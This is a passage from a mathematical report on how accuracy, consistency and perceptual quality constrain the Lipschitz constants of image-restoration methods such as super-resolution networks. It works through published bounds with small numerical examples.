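This is almost exactly 1 for t = 10 and never exceeds 1.65, because distant tokens now receive almost no weight. However, the general bound for this kind of attention gets worse as the number of tokens grows.

LipsFormer, a design from 2023, also changes the other parts of the transformer. It compares tokens by the angle between their vectors, so longer token vectors do not produce larger scores. It also replaces layer normalisation, which divides a token by the spread of its entries and can greatly magnify small changes when that spread is close to zero. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks, and they consider the bounded designs more useful for stabilising training than for certification.

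## What accuracy, consistency and perceptual quality each demand alone

A classifier only has to choose the right label, but people may judge a restored image by how close it is to the true image, how well it agrees with the measurement, or how much it looks like a real photograph. A method can meet one of these demands and fail another, and each affects the Lipschitz constant differently.

### How the three demands differ

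Accuracy is how close the restored signal is to the true one. Researchers usually report it as distortion, the average error over many signals. The most common choice is the mean squared error.

If D is a deterministic degradation and y is the measurement, a restoration f(y) is exactly consistent when D(f(y)) = y. In super-resolution, this means that shrinking the enlarged image gives back the small image it came from. Ohayon, Adrai and colleagues (2023), in *Reasons for the Superiority of Stochastic Estimators over Deterministic Ones*, point out that only a consistent restoration could be the original. They also cite a looser working standard, a peak signal-to-noise ratio of at least 45 decibels between the shrunken image and the small image. On a scale of 0 to 255, that allows a root-mean-square difference of about 1.4 grey levels.

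Perceptual quality is a property of the restored images as a group. Ohayon and colleagues use a definition that Blau and Michaeli proposed in 2018, in which the perceptual index is a distance, such as the Wasserstein distance, between the distribution of restored images and the distribution of natural images. Perceptual quality is perfect when the index is zero. The index does not measure how close a restored image is to its own original or measurement.

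The four-by-four blocks from the start of the report show the differences. Suppose three-quarters of the blocks are a chequerboard of levels 80 and 120, and the other quarter are a uniform grey of level 100. Both kinds give a measured value of 100, so every method in this table is exactly consistent.

| What the method returns | Mean squared error | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| The average of the candidates, a chequerboard of 85 and 115 | 75 | 0 | 0 |
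| Always the chequerboard of 80 and 120 | 100 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Always the uniform block | 300 | 1 | 0.25 |
| A random draw from the posterior | 150 | 1 | 1 |

Precision is the probability that a restored block could occur among the originals. Recall is the probability that an original is one the method could return. The first method has the lowest possible mean squared error, but it returns a faded pattern that no original contains. The second always returns a believable block but never a uniform one. Ohayon and colleagues warn against mistaking high precision for high perceptual quality, because a method can produce only natural-looking images and still leave out many kinds of them. Only the random draw has perfect perceptual quality here, and its mean squared error is twice the minimum.

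Accuracy does not guarantee consistency either. Adding one grey level to every pixel of the first method's output raises its error only from 75 to 76, but the block then averages 101 instead of 100. Perceptual quality guarantees neither accuracy nor consistency. Ohayon and colleagues describe an estimator that ignores the measurement and returns a random natural image, which gives it a perfect perceptual index of zero but makes it useless.

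### Accuracy on two signals with similar measurements

The previous section's bound for two training examples with different targets also applies to restoration, with an allowance for error. Suppose two signals x₁ and x₂ have measurements at most η apart, and a method recovers each signal to within δ. The two errors can bring the outputs closer together than the signals by at most 2δ, so

L ≥ (‖x₁ − x₂‖ − 2δ) / η.

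A uniform block of level 100 and a chequerboard of levels 81 and 121 have measured values of 100 and 101, so η = 1. The blocks differ by 19 at half of the sixteen pixels and by 21 at the other half, so the distance between them is 80.1. If a method recovers both blocks with a root-mean-square error of 1.25 grey levels per pixel, δ is 5 and L must be at least 70. If the error is 5 grey levels, δ is 20 and the minimum falls to 40. At 10 grey levels, δ is 40 and the minimum is about 0.1.

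If the second block is the original chequerboard of 80 and 120, the two measurements are identical, and a deterministic method must have an error of at least 40 on one of the blocks, whatever its Lipschitz constant.

The bound concerns particular pairs of signals, whereas distortion is an average, and minimising it exactly can require a steeper slope than any pair does. Suppose the original is 1 or −1 with equal probability and the measurement adds normal noise with standard deviation 0.1. The estimator with the lowest mean squared error is tanh(100y), which has a slope of 100 at zero. But measurements near zero are so rare that a straight line of slope 1.43, with its output limited to between −1 and 1, has a mean squared error of only about four millionths.

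In *The troublesome kernel*, Gottschling, Antun and colleagues (2020) proved a version of the pair bound for linear degradations and all continuous restoration methods, whether or not they use neural networks. The kernel is the set of signals that the degradation turns into zero, so two images whose difference lies in the kernel have the same measurement. For 4× super-resolution of a 128 by 128 patch, the kernel has 15,360 dimensions.

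Their theorem uses one small number η for both the measurement gap and the recovery error. It also lets the second output be wrong. Suppose a method recovers x to within η, and turns the measurement of another image x′ into something within η of an image x″. If the measurements of x and x′ differ by at most η, then the local Lipschitz constant near the measurement of x is at least

(‖x − x″‖ − 2η) / η.

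If x″ equals x′, the method has recovered two different images from almost the same data, which Gottschling and colleagues call overperformance. If x′ is close to x but x″ is far from both, the method reconstructs one image well and a nearby image badly. In both cases, the method is unstable near the measurement of x.

The same conditions produce hallucinations, which are realistic-looking details that the true image does not contain. Let x′ be x with an added detail that barely affects the measurement. An attacker who sees the measurement of x can add to it the small difference between the two measurements, and the method then returns x′. Because the method is continuous, nearby perturbations have almost the same effect.

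Gottschling and colleagues' general result is weaker than their conclusion that such failures are not rare events. For random noise that can take any value, they prove that the probability of failure is above zero, but it may be extremely small. They also prove that some normal distribution with a mean of length at most η makes failure almost certain. That mean can point straight at the harmful perturbation, and they do not specify in the theorem how small the variance must be. Under further assumptions, they show that the variance can shrink towards zero as the number of measurements grows.

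### Stable methods can hallucinate too

A small Lipschitz constant does not prevent hallucinations. Suppose a detail z changes the measurement by at most δ, and a method with constant L recovers the image x + z to within δ. Now give the method a measurement of x without the detail, with noise of size at most δ. This measurement is at most 2δ from that of x + z, so the output moves by at most 2Lδ. It therefore lies within

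(1 + 2L) · δ

of the image that contains the detail. If L is 2, δ is 0.01 and the detail has size 1, the output is within 0.05 of the wrong image. A smaller constant brings the output even closer to it.

Gottschling and colleagues illustrated this with a network that had learned to recover a brain image with two added drawings. When it reconstructed the plain image, it inserted one of the drawings, which lay in the kernel. A stable method has to give the same answer whether or not such a detail is present, so it must be wrong either about images with the detail or about images without it. Only a large Lipschitz constant would let it get both right.

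They also prove that good test results alone cannot rule out hallucinations, however many images are tested. If a method with a finite constant does well on a finite set of images, which may include the training and test sets, there are infinitely many larger collections on which it hallucinates for every image outside that set. These collections contain images that match the known ones except for a detail the measurement hardly registers. The theorem doesn't show that real photographs or scans form such a collection.

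Low training error can conflict with the best worst-case performance. Suppose the possible originals are the uniform block of 100 and the chequerboard of 80 and 120. The single answer with the smallest worst-case error is a chequerboard of 90 and 110, which is 40 away from each. If a method trained only on the uniform block reaches zero error there, its error on the chequerboard is 80. Gottschling and colleagues prove that the same conflict arises for infinitely many collections of images.

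### What knowledge of the signals can avoid

The pair bound is uninformative if signals with similar measurements are always similar themselves. This can happen even when the degradation has a large kernel, if the set of possible signals is restricted enough.

In a small example, a signal consists of three unknown numbers, and we measure the sum of the first and third and the sum of the second and third. The kernel consists of all multiples of (1, 1, −1). Suppose we know that at most one of the three numbers is nonzero. Two such signals differ in at most two places, so their difference is never a nonzero multiple of (1, 1, −1), and each possible pair of measurements comes from exactly one signal. One of the hardest pairs of signals to separate is (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0.618). These signals are 1.18 apart and their measurements are 0.73 apart, a ratio of 1.62. An exact recovery method therefore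 exists with a Lipschitz constant of 1.62 on the measurements that can occur.

Compressed sensing extends this idea to images that a few large coefficients describe well, such as the coefficients of wavelets (small localised wave patterns). Gottschling and colleagues state that methods built on such a model typically avoid both the stability bound and the transfer of details. The methods require the degradation to satisfy the robust null space property, which keeps different approximately sparse signals distinguishable after measurement. Averaging four-by-four blocks does not distinguish a uniform block from a chequerboard, so a model that includes both still has the problem. Some studies that Gottschling and colleagues cite found sparse methods sensitive to worst-case noise, while others found them robust, perhaps because the implementations differed.

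Their second positive result concerns the same collections on which a fixed method hallucinates. An algorithm that knows the collection can avoid the hallucination on clean measurements by choosing a different network for each measurement, and it can recover every image in the collection to within δ. The pair bound still applies to the whole procedure. If two very different images have almost the same measurement and the procedure recovers both, its output must change sharply between those measurements, so the procedure is still unstable.

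Designers can also give up some accuracy to gain stability. A simple way is to add noise to the measurements during training, so that the network can no longer rely on tiny differences between them. Gottschling and colleagues consider it difficult in general to find the best balance between accuracy and stability.

### Exact consistency

Consistency on its own has a minimum cost that we can calculate exactly for linear degradations. Let the degradation multiply the signal by a matrix A whose rows are linearly independent, so that every measurement has at least one consistent signal. Let σ be A's smallest singular value. If Af(y) = y for every measurement y, then

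L ≥ 1/σ.

To prove this, let u be the unit vector in measurement space that corresponds to σ. Changing the signal by v changes the measurement along u by at most σ‖v‖. If two measurements differ by tu, with t > 0, then consistent outputs for them must differ by some v with Av = tu, so ‖v‖ is at least t/σ. Since the inputs differ by t, the magnification is at least 1/σ.

The pseudo-inverse attains this minimum. It is the linear method that returns, for each measurement, the shortest signal consistent with it.

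When A averages over four-by-four blocks, each of its rows has sixteen nonzero entries of 1/16 and therefore length ¼. The rows do not overlap, so every singular value is ¼ and L must be at least 4. The pseudo-inverse copies each measured pixel into all sixteen positions of its block. Raising one measured pixel by 1 raises sixteen output pixels by 1, which is a change of length 4. The constant of 4 reflects only the larger number of pixels in the output, because no output pixel changes by more than its measured counterpart.

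The minimum Lipschitz constant can be even lower. In a simple model of magnetic resonance imaging, the scanner records some of the image's Fourier coefficients, which are the strengths of the wave patterns that make it up. With the usual scaling, the rows of A are perpendicular and have length 1, so the minimum constant is 1.

Blur can force an exactly consistent method to have a very large Lipschitz constant. Suppose a blur replaces each pixel in a row with 60 per cent of its own value plus 20 per cent of each neighbour's, and treat the row as a closed loop so that the ends need no special rule. A pattern that alternates between 1 and −1 then alternates between 0.2 and −0.2, and no other pattern shrinks more. Exact consistency therefore requires a constant of 5 after one pass and 5¹⁰, or almost 9.8 million, after ten. With ten passes, a measurement error of 0.001 grey levels in this pattern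 would become an error of nearly 10,000 grey levels in the restored row.

Allowing a small mismatch can remove this cost. Suppose Af(y) may differ from y by up to τ. For two measurements that differ by t in the direction u, the bound becomes

L ≥ (1 − 2τ/t) / σ.

After ten passes of the blur, an alternating pattern with an amplitude of 100 grey levels has a measured amplitude of only 0.00001. A method can omit the pattern and still stay far below the mismatch of 1.4 grey levels that the 45-decibel standard permits. A practical standard therefore places almost no constraint on the least informative directions, which are the ones that make exact consistency so demanding. For block averaging, the same standard makes almost no difference. With 1,024 measured pixels, τ is about 46, while an all-black and an all-white measurement differ by 8,160, so the minimum only falls from 4 to about 3.96.

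Consistency also puts no upper limit on the Lipschitz constant. Any consistent output is the pseudo-inverse's output plus an element of the kernel, which consistency does not restrict. Any super-resolution network can be made exactly consistent by adding the same value to every pixel in each four-by-four block so that the block's average matches the measured pixel. This correction does not change the pattern inside a block, so a network that switches from a uniform block to a chequerboard when the measured value rises from 100 to 101 will still do so.

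### Perceptual quality and distortion in a denoising problem

The denoising example from the beginning of the report shows how little perceptual quality can require. The measurement is Y = X + N, where the original X and the noise N both have variance 1. The posterior mean Y/2 has the lowest possible mean squared error.

Consider the estimators aY for different values of a. Their mean squared error is

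2a² − 2a + 1 = ½ + 2(a − ½)².

The output aY is normal with standard deviation √2 · |a|, and the originals have standard deviation 1. The 2-Wasserstein distance between two normal distributions with the same mean is the difference between their standard deviations.

| Estimator | Lipschitz constant | Mean squared error | Perceptual index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Y/2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| 0.6Y | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.15 |
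| Y/√2 | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0 |
| Y | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.41 |
| −Y/√2 | 0.71 | 3.41 | 0 |

The estimator Y/2 gives values too close to zero, just as an average over candidate images looks too smooth. The outputs of Y/√2 have exactly the same spread as the originals. Y/√2 has a higher Lipschitz constant than Y/2, but it still shrinks every perturbation. The estimator in the last row also has perfect perceptual quality, but it gets the sign wrong most of the time.

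The first three rows illustrate the tradeoff between perception and distortion that Blau and Michaeli identified. Once an estimator has the lowest possible distortion, improving its perceptual index usually means accepting a larger error. In this example, we can find the exact price. The error of Y/2 is uncorrelated with anything an estimator can compute from Y, even with the help of independent random numbers. The mean squared error of any estimator is therefore ½ plus its average squared distance from Y/2. That average is at least the squared Wasserstein distance between the two output distributions. Y/2 has a perceptual index of 0.29, so an estimator with an index of P, where P is at most 0.29, must lie at least 0.29 − P away from it. Its mean squared error is thus at least

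½ + (0.29 − P)².

The estimators aY with a between ½ and 1/√2 reach this bound, so no method can do better. Perfect perceptual quality raises the error from 0.50 to 0.59.

A posterior sampler adds random noise of variance ½ to Y/2. This makes the output variance 1 but raises the mean squared error to 1, which is higher. Ohayon and colleagues note more generally that a posterior sampler does not always have the lowest error among methods with perfect perceptual quality.

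However, Y/√2 is not consistent. The equation D(f(y)) = y makes sense only for a deterministic degradation, so for random ones Ohayon and colleagues call an estimator consistent if the measurement has the same distribution given the restored signal as it has given the original. When the original is 1, the measurement is normal with mean 1 and variance 1, but when Y/√2 is 1, the measurement must be √2, or about 1.41. Y/√2 has a low Lipschitz constant because it achieves perfect perceptual quality without consistency. No deterministic estimator can achieve both exactly unless the degradation is invertible.

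### A measurement with fewer dimensions than the signal

In the denoising example, the measurement has as many dimensions as the signal, but super-resolution has to turn 1,024 numbers into 16,384. Perceptual quality can then require a large Lipschitz constant even when consistency is not required, because a function with a finite Lipschitz constant cannot raise the dimension of a set.

Suppose the originals are spread evenly over a square with side 1, and the measurement is a single number between 0 and 1. A deterministic method with constant L then traces a curve of length at most L. The points within a distance r of this curve cover an area of at most 2rL + πr², which is about a fifth of the square when L = 10 and r = 0.01. All of the square's probability has to move onto the curve, so the Wasserstein distance is at least the average distance from a random point to the curve. Integrating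 the uncovered area over r shows that this average is at least about 1/(4L). The perceptual index is therefore at least about 0.025 when L = 10 and 0.0025 when L = 100. No finite constant allows a perfect index. Some continuous curves pass through every point of a square, but they have no finite Lipschitz constant.

The argument for m measured numbers and a signal with N numbers, where N is larger than m, is similar:

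1. Scale the measurements so that they fit in an m-dimensional cube with side 1, and divide it into small cubes with side r. There are about r⁻ᵐ of them.
2. The points in one small cube are at most √m · r apart, so their outputs fit inside a ball of radius L · √m · r.
3. The volume of that ball in N dimensions is proportional to rᴺ.
4. All the outputs together therefore fit inside a volume proportional to rᴺ⁻ᵐ, which shrinks to zero as r does.

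The outputs thus occupy no volume. If the originals have a probability density over the whole N-dimensional space, an original has zero probability of being a possible output, so perfect perceptual quality is impossible. Salmona, Desolneux and colleagues (2022) similarly observe in *Can Push-forward Generative Models Fit Multimodal Distributions?* that a network that generates images from random numbers needs at least as many input numbers as output numbers to reproduce a distribution that covers the whole space.

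Whether this limit matters for photographs depends on how many dimensions they occupy. Salmona and colleagues note that real data probably lie near sets with far fewer dimensions than pixels. If natural images filled only 500 dimensions, 1,024 measured numbers would be enough, and the argument would give no lower bound on L. The argument would apply again if the small image had only 100 pixels.

### Signals in separate clusters

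Perceptual quality can also require a large Lipschitz constant when the dimensions match, if the originals form clusters with little between them. Salmona and colleagues studied this for networks whose input is a standard normal vector, such as generative adversarial networks (GANs) and variational autoencoders. They call these push-forward models because the network transforms the probability distribution of the input into that of the output.

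For a single number, the cost follows from the fact that an increasing function preserves probability. If the function stretches a short interval by a factor of 10, the same probability covers ten times the length, so the density falls to a tenth. The slope at any point is therefore the input density divided by the output density. Let the target be an even mixture of two normal distributions with standard deviation σ, whose centres lie a distance d apart. The function must send the middle of the input, where the density is highest, to the midpoint between the clusters, where the target density is very low. Its slope there is

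σ · exp(d² / (8σ²)).

Salmona and colleagues proved that no push-forward model can reproduce this mixture exactly with a smaller Lipschitz constant, in any number of dimensions. With σ = 1, the minimum is 7.4 for clusters 4 apart, about 2,980 for clusters 8 apart and about 268,000 for clusters 10 apart. If one cluster holds only a tenth of the probability, their bound falls by a little more than half. If there is no probability between the clusters, no finite constant is enough.

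The proof uses the isoperimetric inequality for normal distributions, which is related to the condition behind the law of robustness. Any boundary that divides a standard normal distribution into two halves must pass through regions of substantial density. A function with a small Lipschitz constant maps some of the probability near that boundary into the gap between the clusters.

The exponential growth applies only to an exact match. For two disconnected clusters of equal weight, Salmona and colleagues also give a lower bound on the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. If the clusters are 2 apart, the distance is at least 0.34 for a model with Lipschitz constant 1, 0.04 for constant 10 and 0.004 for constant 100. The bound is roughly inversely proportional to the constant.

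For the two normal clusters 8 apart, a close match likewise needs a much smaller Lipschitz constant than an exact one. Replacing the steepest part of the exact function with a straight line, for inputs between −0.02 and 0.02, lowers the constant from about 2,980 to about 93. Only those inputs, which have a total probability of 1.6 per cent, produce outputs with the wrong distribution. Almost all of the extra steepness kept the region between the clusters as empty as it should be.

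In experiments on single numbers and images, Salmona and colleagues found that GANs and variational autoencoders had difficulty reproducing distributions with several clusters. Diffusion models, which turn noise into an image over many steps, seemed to reproduce them even though the network applied at each step kept a fairly small Lipschitz constant. This is consistent with the theorem, which concerns the whole map from noise to image. That map can have a large constant even if each step has a moderate one, because the constants can multiply across steps.

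These bounds do not carry over directly to a restoration network, because it starts from a measurement instead of a standard normal vector. If the measurements already form clusters, the network has less separating to do. Suppose the originals are numbers in two equal clusters, centred at −4 and 4, each with standard deviation 1, and the measurement adds normal noise. An increasing function can turn the distribution of measurements into that of the originals. With noise of standard deviation 0.5, the measurements still form two distinct clusters, and the function's slope at the midpoint is 4.4. With noise of standard deviation 3, the measurements largely fill the gap, and the slope rises to about 424.

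## Why perceptual quality and consistency together drive the constant up

The estimator Y/√2 from the previous section has perfect perceptual quality and a Lipschitz constant of 0.71. For block averaging, the pseudo-inverse is exactly consistent and has a constant of 4. Neither property alone therefore requires a large constant. But unless the measurement determines the original, a deterministic estimator that comes close to having both does.

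### Only a posterior sampler has both

Suppose four originals, A, B, C and D, are equally common. The degradation turns A and B into measurement 1, and C and D into measurement 2. A consistent deterministic estimator must return the same original, say A, every time it receives measurement 1. Measurement 1 occurs half the time, so A makes up half of the outputs but only a quarter of the originals, and B never appears. A consistent method can return A and B a quarter of the time each only by choosing between them at random, with equal probability, whenever it receives measurement 1, as a posterior sampler does.

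In *Reasons for the Superiority of Stochastic Estimators over Deterministic Ones*, Ohayon and colleagues proved this for every deterministic degradation. An estimator has perfect consistency and perfect perceptual quality if and only if it is a posterior sampler. The proof applies Bayes' rule to the estimator's own outputs:

P(output is x, given y) = P(measurement is y, given output x) · P(output is x) / P(y).

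Perfect consistency means that the first factor on the right is the same as for originals, so we can replace "output" with "original" there. Perfect perceptual quality allows the same replacement in the second factor. The right-hand side is then Bayes' rule for the posterior, so the estimator's outputs for y follow the posterior distribution. (For continuous signals, densities take the place of probabilities.)

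Conversely, a posterior sampler is consistent because it returns only originals that could have produced the measurement. Its perceptual quality is perfect because its outputs, averaged over all measurements, have the same distribution as the originals.

Because a deterministic estimator gives each measurement a single output, it can be a posterior sampler only if the degradation is invertible. Ohayon and colleagues also conclude that if a network's design forces its outputs to be consistent, training it only to produce natural-looking images is enough in principle to make it a posterior sampler, because no other solution is optimal. When the degradation isn't invertible, this training pushes a deterministic network towards a solution it cannot reach.

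The theorem rules out perfection but gives no reason why a deterministic estimator could not come very close with a moderate Lipschitz constant.

### Filling a disk with a curve

Ohayon and colleagues used a small geometric problem to show what coming close involves. The original is a random point in a disk of radius 1, and the measurement y is its horizontal coordinate. The method has to supply the vertical coordinate, which can lie anywhere between −√(1 − y²) and √(1 − y²). They considered the estimators

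f(y) = (y, √(1 − y²) · sin(αy)),

which are exactly consistent because the first coordinate of the output is always y. The number α sets how often the curve swings up and down. At y = 0, the first coordinate changes at rate 1 and the second at rate α, so the slope is √(1 + α²). For α = 1 this is about 1.4, and the curve crosses the disk once in a gentle arc. For α = 50 it is about 50, and the curve zigzags through the whole disk.

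These slopes describe the middle of the disk. The global Lipschitz constant is infinite in both cases because the height √(1 − y²) drops vertically at the left and right edges, like the square root at the start of the report. This is an accident of the formula, since if α is a multiple of π, such as 16π (about 50.3), the sine reaches zero at the edges and cancels the steep part, making the constant finite. The comparison between the two curves therefore has to use the interior slopes.

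Ohayon and colleagues drew 1,000 outputs from each estimator and 1,000 originals, and estimated precision and recall with a standard method that counts a point as covered if it lies close enough to the sampled points of the other group. Both curves had almost perfect estimated precision. The zigzag also had almost perfect estimated recall, while the gentle curve's was much lower. The true recall is zero for both, because a curve has no area. Ohayon and colleagues point out that a sufficiently erratic deterministic estimator can score misleadingly high on measures of this kind.

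The sine curve does not come arbitrarily close to perfect perceptual quality, even with a very large α. A sine wave spends more time near its peaks than near its middle, so about two-thirds of the outputs lie in the outer half of the available height, while only half of the originals do. A triangular wave has straight strokes and spends equal time at every height, so Ohayon and colleagues switched to one to prove that the perceptual index can approach zero. They also replaced the disk with a square of side 1. The measurement is again the horizontal coordinate.

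If the wave goes up and down f times, it divides the square into 2f vertical strips of width 1/(2f), each crossed by one straight stroke. Moving every point of the square horizontally onto the stroke in its strip turns the distribution of the originals into that of the outputs. On average a point moves a third of the strip's width, so the perceptual index, which is the Wasserstein distance between the two distributions, is at most 1/(6f). The strokes have slope 2f, so the estimator's Lipschitz constant is √(1 + 4f²), or about 2f. Raising f from 10 to 100 therefore raises the constant from about 20 to about 200 and lowers the bound on the perceptual index from 0.017 to 0.0017.

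No estimator with constant L can do much better than the zigzag here. By the area argument in the previous section, a curve with constant L has a perceptual index of at least about 1/(4L), and the zigzag's is at most about 1/(3L).

Training can also produce an erratic curve like the hand-made zigzag. Ohayon and colleagues trained a deterministic network on the disk problem as part of a GAN, in which a second network learns to tell outputs from originals and the first learns to produce outputs that the second misclassifies. The trained curve was far less erratic than the hand-made one. When they searched for the worst perturbation of length up to 0.001 at each input, the vertical coordinate moved by a root-mean-square distance of 0.0036. Penalizing such changes during training reduced this to 0.0008, but the network then covered less of the disk and had lower recall.

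Ohayon and colleagues give an example in which the originals fill a ring between two ellipses. They state that a continuous consistent estimator can never approach perfect perceptual quality there, however erratic it is, because its curve has to pass through the hole. This seems too strong, because the curve can cross the hole quickly. If it crosses 1,000 times and each crossing takes up a millionth of the range of y, only about one output in a thousand lies in the hole. Steeper crossings can make that share as small as one likes. A gap among the originals therefore raises the required Lipschitz constant but does not put a positive lower bound on the perceptual index.

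### Measuring both properties with one number

To turn these examples into a theorem, Ohayon and colleagues' *The Perception-Robustness Tradeoff* uses a single measure of how close an estimator comes to perfect perceptual quality and consistency, the joint perceptual index W. W is the Wasserstein distance between the distribution of (restored image, measurement) pairs and that of (true image, measurement) pairs. If W is zero, the outputs for each measurement follow the posterior, so both properties are perfect. For a deterministic estimator, W is above zero unless the degradation is invertible.

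For a deterministic degradation D, we can check that W also behaves sensibly when both properties are only approximate. Let d be the Lipschitz constant of D, P the ordinary perceptual index, and τ the average distance between D(f(y)) and y. In the Euclidean norm,

W ≤ √(1 + d²) · P + τ.

We can see this by first replacing each measurement in the restored pairs with D(f(y)), which moves the pairs by τ on average, and then matching restored images with true images so that the average distance between them is as small as possible. If two images are a distance r apart, their measurements are at most d · r apart, so the pairs are at most √(1 + d²) · r apart. In the other direction, W is never smaller than P, and τ is at most √(1 + d²) · W. A method therefore has a small W exactly when its outputs look natural as a group and nearly agree with the measurements. For averaging over four-by-four blocks,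 d is ¼ and the factor √(1 + d²) is only 1.03.

Many designers aim for a small W, whether or not they describe the goal this way. In a conditional GAN, the second network receives each image together with its measurement and learns to distinguish true pairs from restored ones, so the first network has to make the restored pairs look like true ones. Designers often give the restoring network random numbers as input, but Ohayon and colleagues note that such networks tend to ignore them, and that many implementations leave them out for this reason. Some users also want a single answer. A radiologist, for example, may not want two different reconstructions from the same scan.

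### The theorem and its proof

Theorem 4.1 of *The Perception-Robustness Tradeoff* states that if the degradation is not invertible, then for every γ > 0 there are positive constants m₁ and m₂ such that

L ≥ m₁/√W − m₂

for every deterministic estimator with W ≤ γ. The constants depend on the images, the degradation, γ and the norm, but not on the estimator. It makes no difference how the method works or how anyone trained it.

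The proof looks for one measurement with two very different plausible originals, and shows that the estimator must come close to both of them using measurements that are almost the same. The version below uses the Euclidean norm and the average distance for W:

1. Because the degradation is not invertible, there is a set S of ambiguous measurements, with some probability s > 0. For each measurement y in S, there are two sets of originals at least a distance β apart, and the posterior gives each set a probability of at least k.
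2. Match true pairs with restored pairs in the cheapest way, so that the average distance between partners is W.
3. Markov's inequality states that a quantity that is never negative exceeds any given threshold with probability at most its average divided by the threshold. Partners are therefore at least t√W apart with probability at most W/(t√W), which is √W/t.
4. Call y a failure for one of its two sets if every original in that set has a partner at least t√W away. Each failure accounts for a share k or more of distant partners, so failures have a total probability of at most √W/(tk). Choose t large enough to keep this below s/2 for every W up to γ.
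5. Fewer than half of the ambiguous measurements, by probability, are then failures for the first set, and fewer than half for the second. Some measurement y is a failure for neither.
6. For this y, there are two originals x₁ and x₂ at least β apart, and each has a restored partner within t√W. Write the partners as (f(y₁), y₁) and (f(y₂), y₂).
7. Both y₁ and y₂ lie within t√W of y, so they are at most 2t√W apart. The outputs f(y₁) and f(y₂) lie within t√W of x₁ and x₂, so they are at least β − 2t√W apart.

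Dividing the distance between the outputs by the distance between the inputs gives

L ≥ (β − 2t√W)/(2t√W) = β/(2t√W) − 1.

Here m₁ is β/(2t) and m₂ is 1. Other norms change both by fixed factors.

Step 1 needs a single β that works for all of S. Non-invertibility only guarantees that each ambiguous measurement has some gap between plausible originals, and the gaps might shrink towards zero from one measurement to the next. Ohayon and colleagues get a single β by sorting the measurements into sets with a gap of at least 1, at least ½, at least ⅓ and so on. Every ambiguous measurement belongs to at least one of these sets. If every set had probability zero, their union would too, so at least one has positive probability and can serve as S. The same argument provides a single k.

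The proof does not require the estimator to be accurate, unlike the pair bound of Gottschling and colleagues, which applies to a method that recovers two particular signals well. According to Ohayon and colleagues, a designer cannot remove their tradeoff by avoiding overfitting or the "overperformance" that Gottschling and colleagues describe. A deterministic method can have a smaller constant only if W is larger, which means worse perceptual quality, worse consistency or both.

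### Square root or inverse proportion

The theorem has √W in the denominator, but Ohayon and colleagues describe the bound in the paper's text as "inversely proportional" to W. The difference is large when W is small. If W falls by a factor of 100, 1/√W grows by a factor of 10 and 1/W by a factor of 100.

The proof appears to support the stronger statement, and only the threshold in step 3 has to change. If we ask how often partners are at least tW apart, instead of t√W, Markov's inequality gives a probability of at most W/(tW) = 1/t. This no longer depends on W. Any t above 2/(ks) keeps the failures below s/2, and the remaining steps go through with tW in place of t√W. The result is

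L ≥ βks/(4W) − 1.

The paper covers the whole family of Wasserstein distances that average the p-th power of the distance and then take the p-th root. In that setting, the original threshold for the p-th power is tᵖ · W^(p/2), and the new one is tᵖ · Wᵖ. Markov's inequality then gives 1/tᵖ, and the bound becomes m₁/W − m₂ with

m₁ = (β/2) · (ks/2)^(1/p).

The limit γ is also no longer needed. The original proof could already have given the stronger bound, because the theorem holds for every γ and m₁ in the proof is proportional to 1/√γ. Setting γ equal to the estimator's own index W turns m₁/√W into a constant divided by W.

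In the square, the posterior for each measurement spreads the vertical coordinate evenly between 0 and 1. If the two sets are the lowest and highest quarters, they are β = ½ apart and each has probability k = ¼. Every measurement is ambiguous, so s = 1. The new bound is then L ≥ 1/(32W) − 1, which is positive when W is below 1/32. With γ = 1, the square-root version is L ≥ 1/(32√W) − 1, which is positive only when W is below 1/1,024.

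We now compare the new bound with the triangular zigzag. Moving a point horizontally changes both its first coordinate and its measurement, so the joint perceptual index is at most 0.236/f, which is √2 times the figure found earlier.

| Number of waves f | Lipschitz constant of the zigzag | Joint perceptual index, at most | Smallest constant the bound allows at that index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 0.0236 | 0.3 |
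| 100 | 200 | 0.00236 | 12 |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 0.000236 | 132 |

The zigzag's constant is never more than about 0.47/W, so no lower bound that holds for every non-invertible degradation can grow faster than 1/W. The rate in the stronger version is therefore the best possible, but the constant m₁ is not. For large f, the zigzag's constant is about fifteen times what the bound requires. The area argument gives a larger lower bound of about 1/(4W) for this example, but the theorem is more general because it also applies when the measurement has as many dimensions as the signal, a case where the area argument fails.

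### What the bound means for photographs

Calculating m₁ for the square is easy because the posterior is known. For photographs, it would require knowing how far apart the plausible originals of a small image are and how much probability each group has. Ohayon and colleagues estimate neither and prove only that a positive m₁ exists. By contrast, Salmona and colleagues' bound for generative models gives an explicit number once the distance between two clusters and their spread are known. The joint perceptual index of a real method is also unknown because, as Ohayon, Michaeli and Elad (2024) note in *Posterior-Mean Rectified Flow*, computing such distances for high-dimensional distributions is intractable, so researchers use approximations. The theorem therefore predicts that the constant rises as W falls, but not how large it must be for any given super-resolution network.

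The formula for m₁ shows which problems should be hard. The bound is strong when many measurements are ambiguous, the plausible originals differ greatly and none of them is very unlikely. In the version with average distances, m₁ is proportional to k. If the posterior gives 99.9 per cent of its probability to nearly identical images and 0.1 per cent to something quite different, then k is at most 0.001 for that pair of sets. The degradation is not invertible, but W has to be extremely small before the bound forces a large L. A designer can then ignore the rare alternative with little loss.

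Another limit is that L describes the worst pair of inputs, so a method with a large constant can be unstable near one measurement and stable near all the others. However, the proof supports a stronger conclusion than the theorem states. If we make t ten times as large, fewer than 5 per cent of the ambiguous measurements are failures for each set, so at least 90 per cent are failures for neither. Each of those has two measurements within tW of it whose outputs are at least β − 2tW apart. The magnification this guarantees is roughly a tenth of the original bound. For the square with W = 0.000236, at least 90 per cent of measurements have two inputs within 0.02 of them between which the magnification is 12 or more. A small enough W therefore implies widespread instability, although again nobody knows how small W would have to be for photographs.

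The inputs y₁ and y₂ are both measurements that can occur, so the result is more relevant than a large global constant, which could come from inputs no camera produces. But the adversarial change turns one possible measurement into another, and the outputs for both may be good restorations. Ohayon and colleagues conclude in their abstract that methods with high perceptual quality and consistency are necessarily more susceptible to adversarial attacks. This follows if an attack counts as successful whenever it changes the output a great deal, but the changed output need not be worse.

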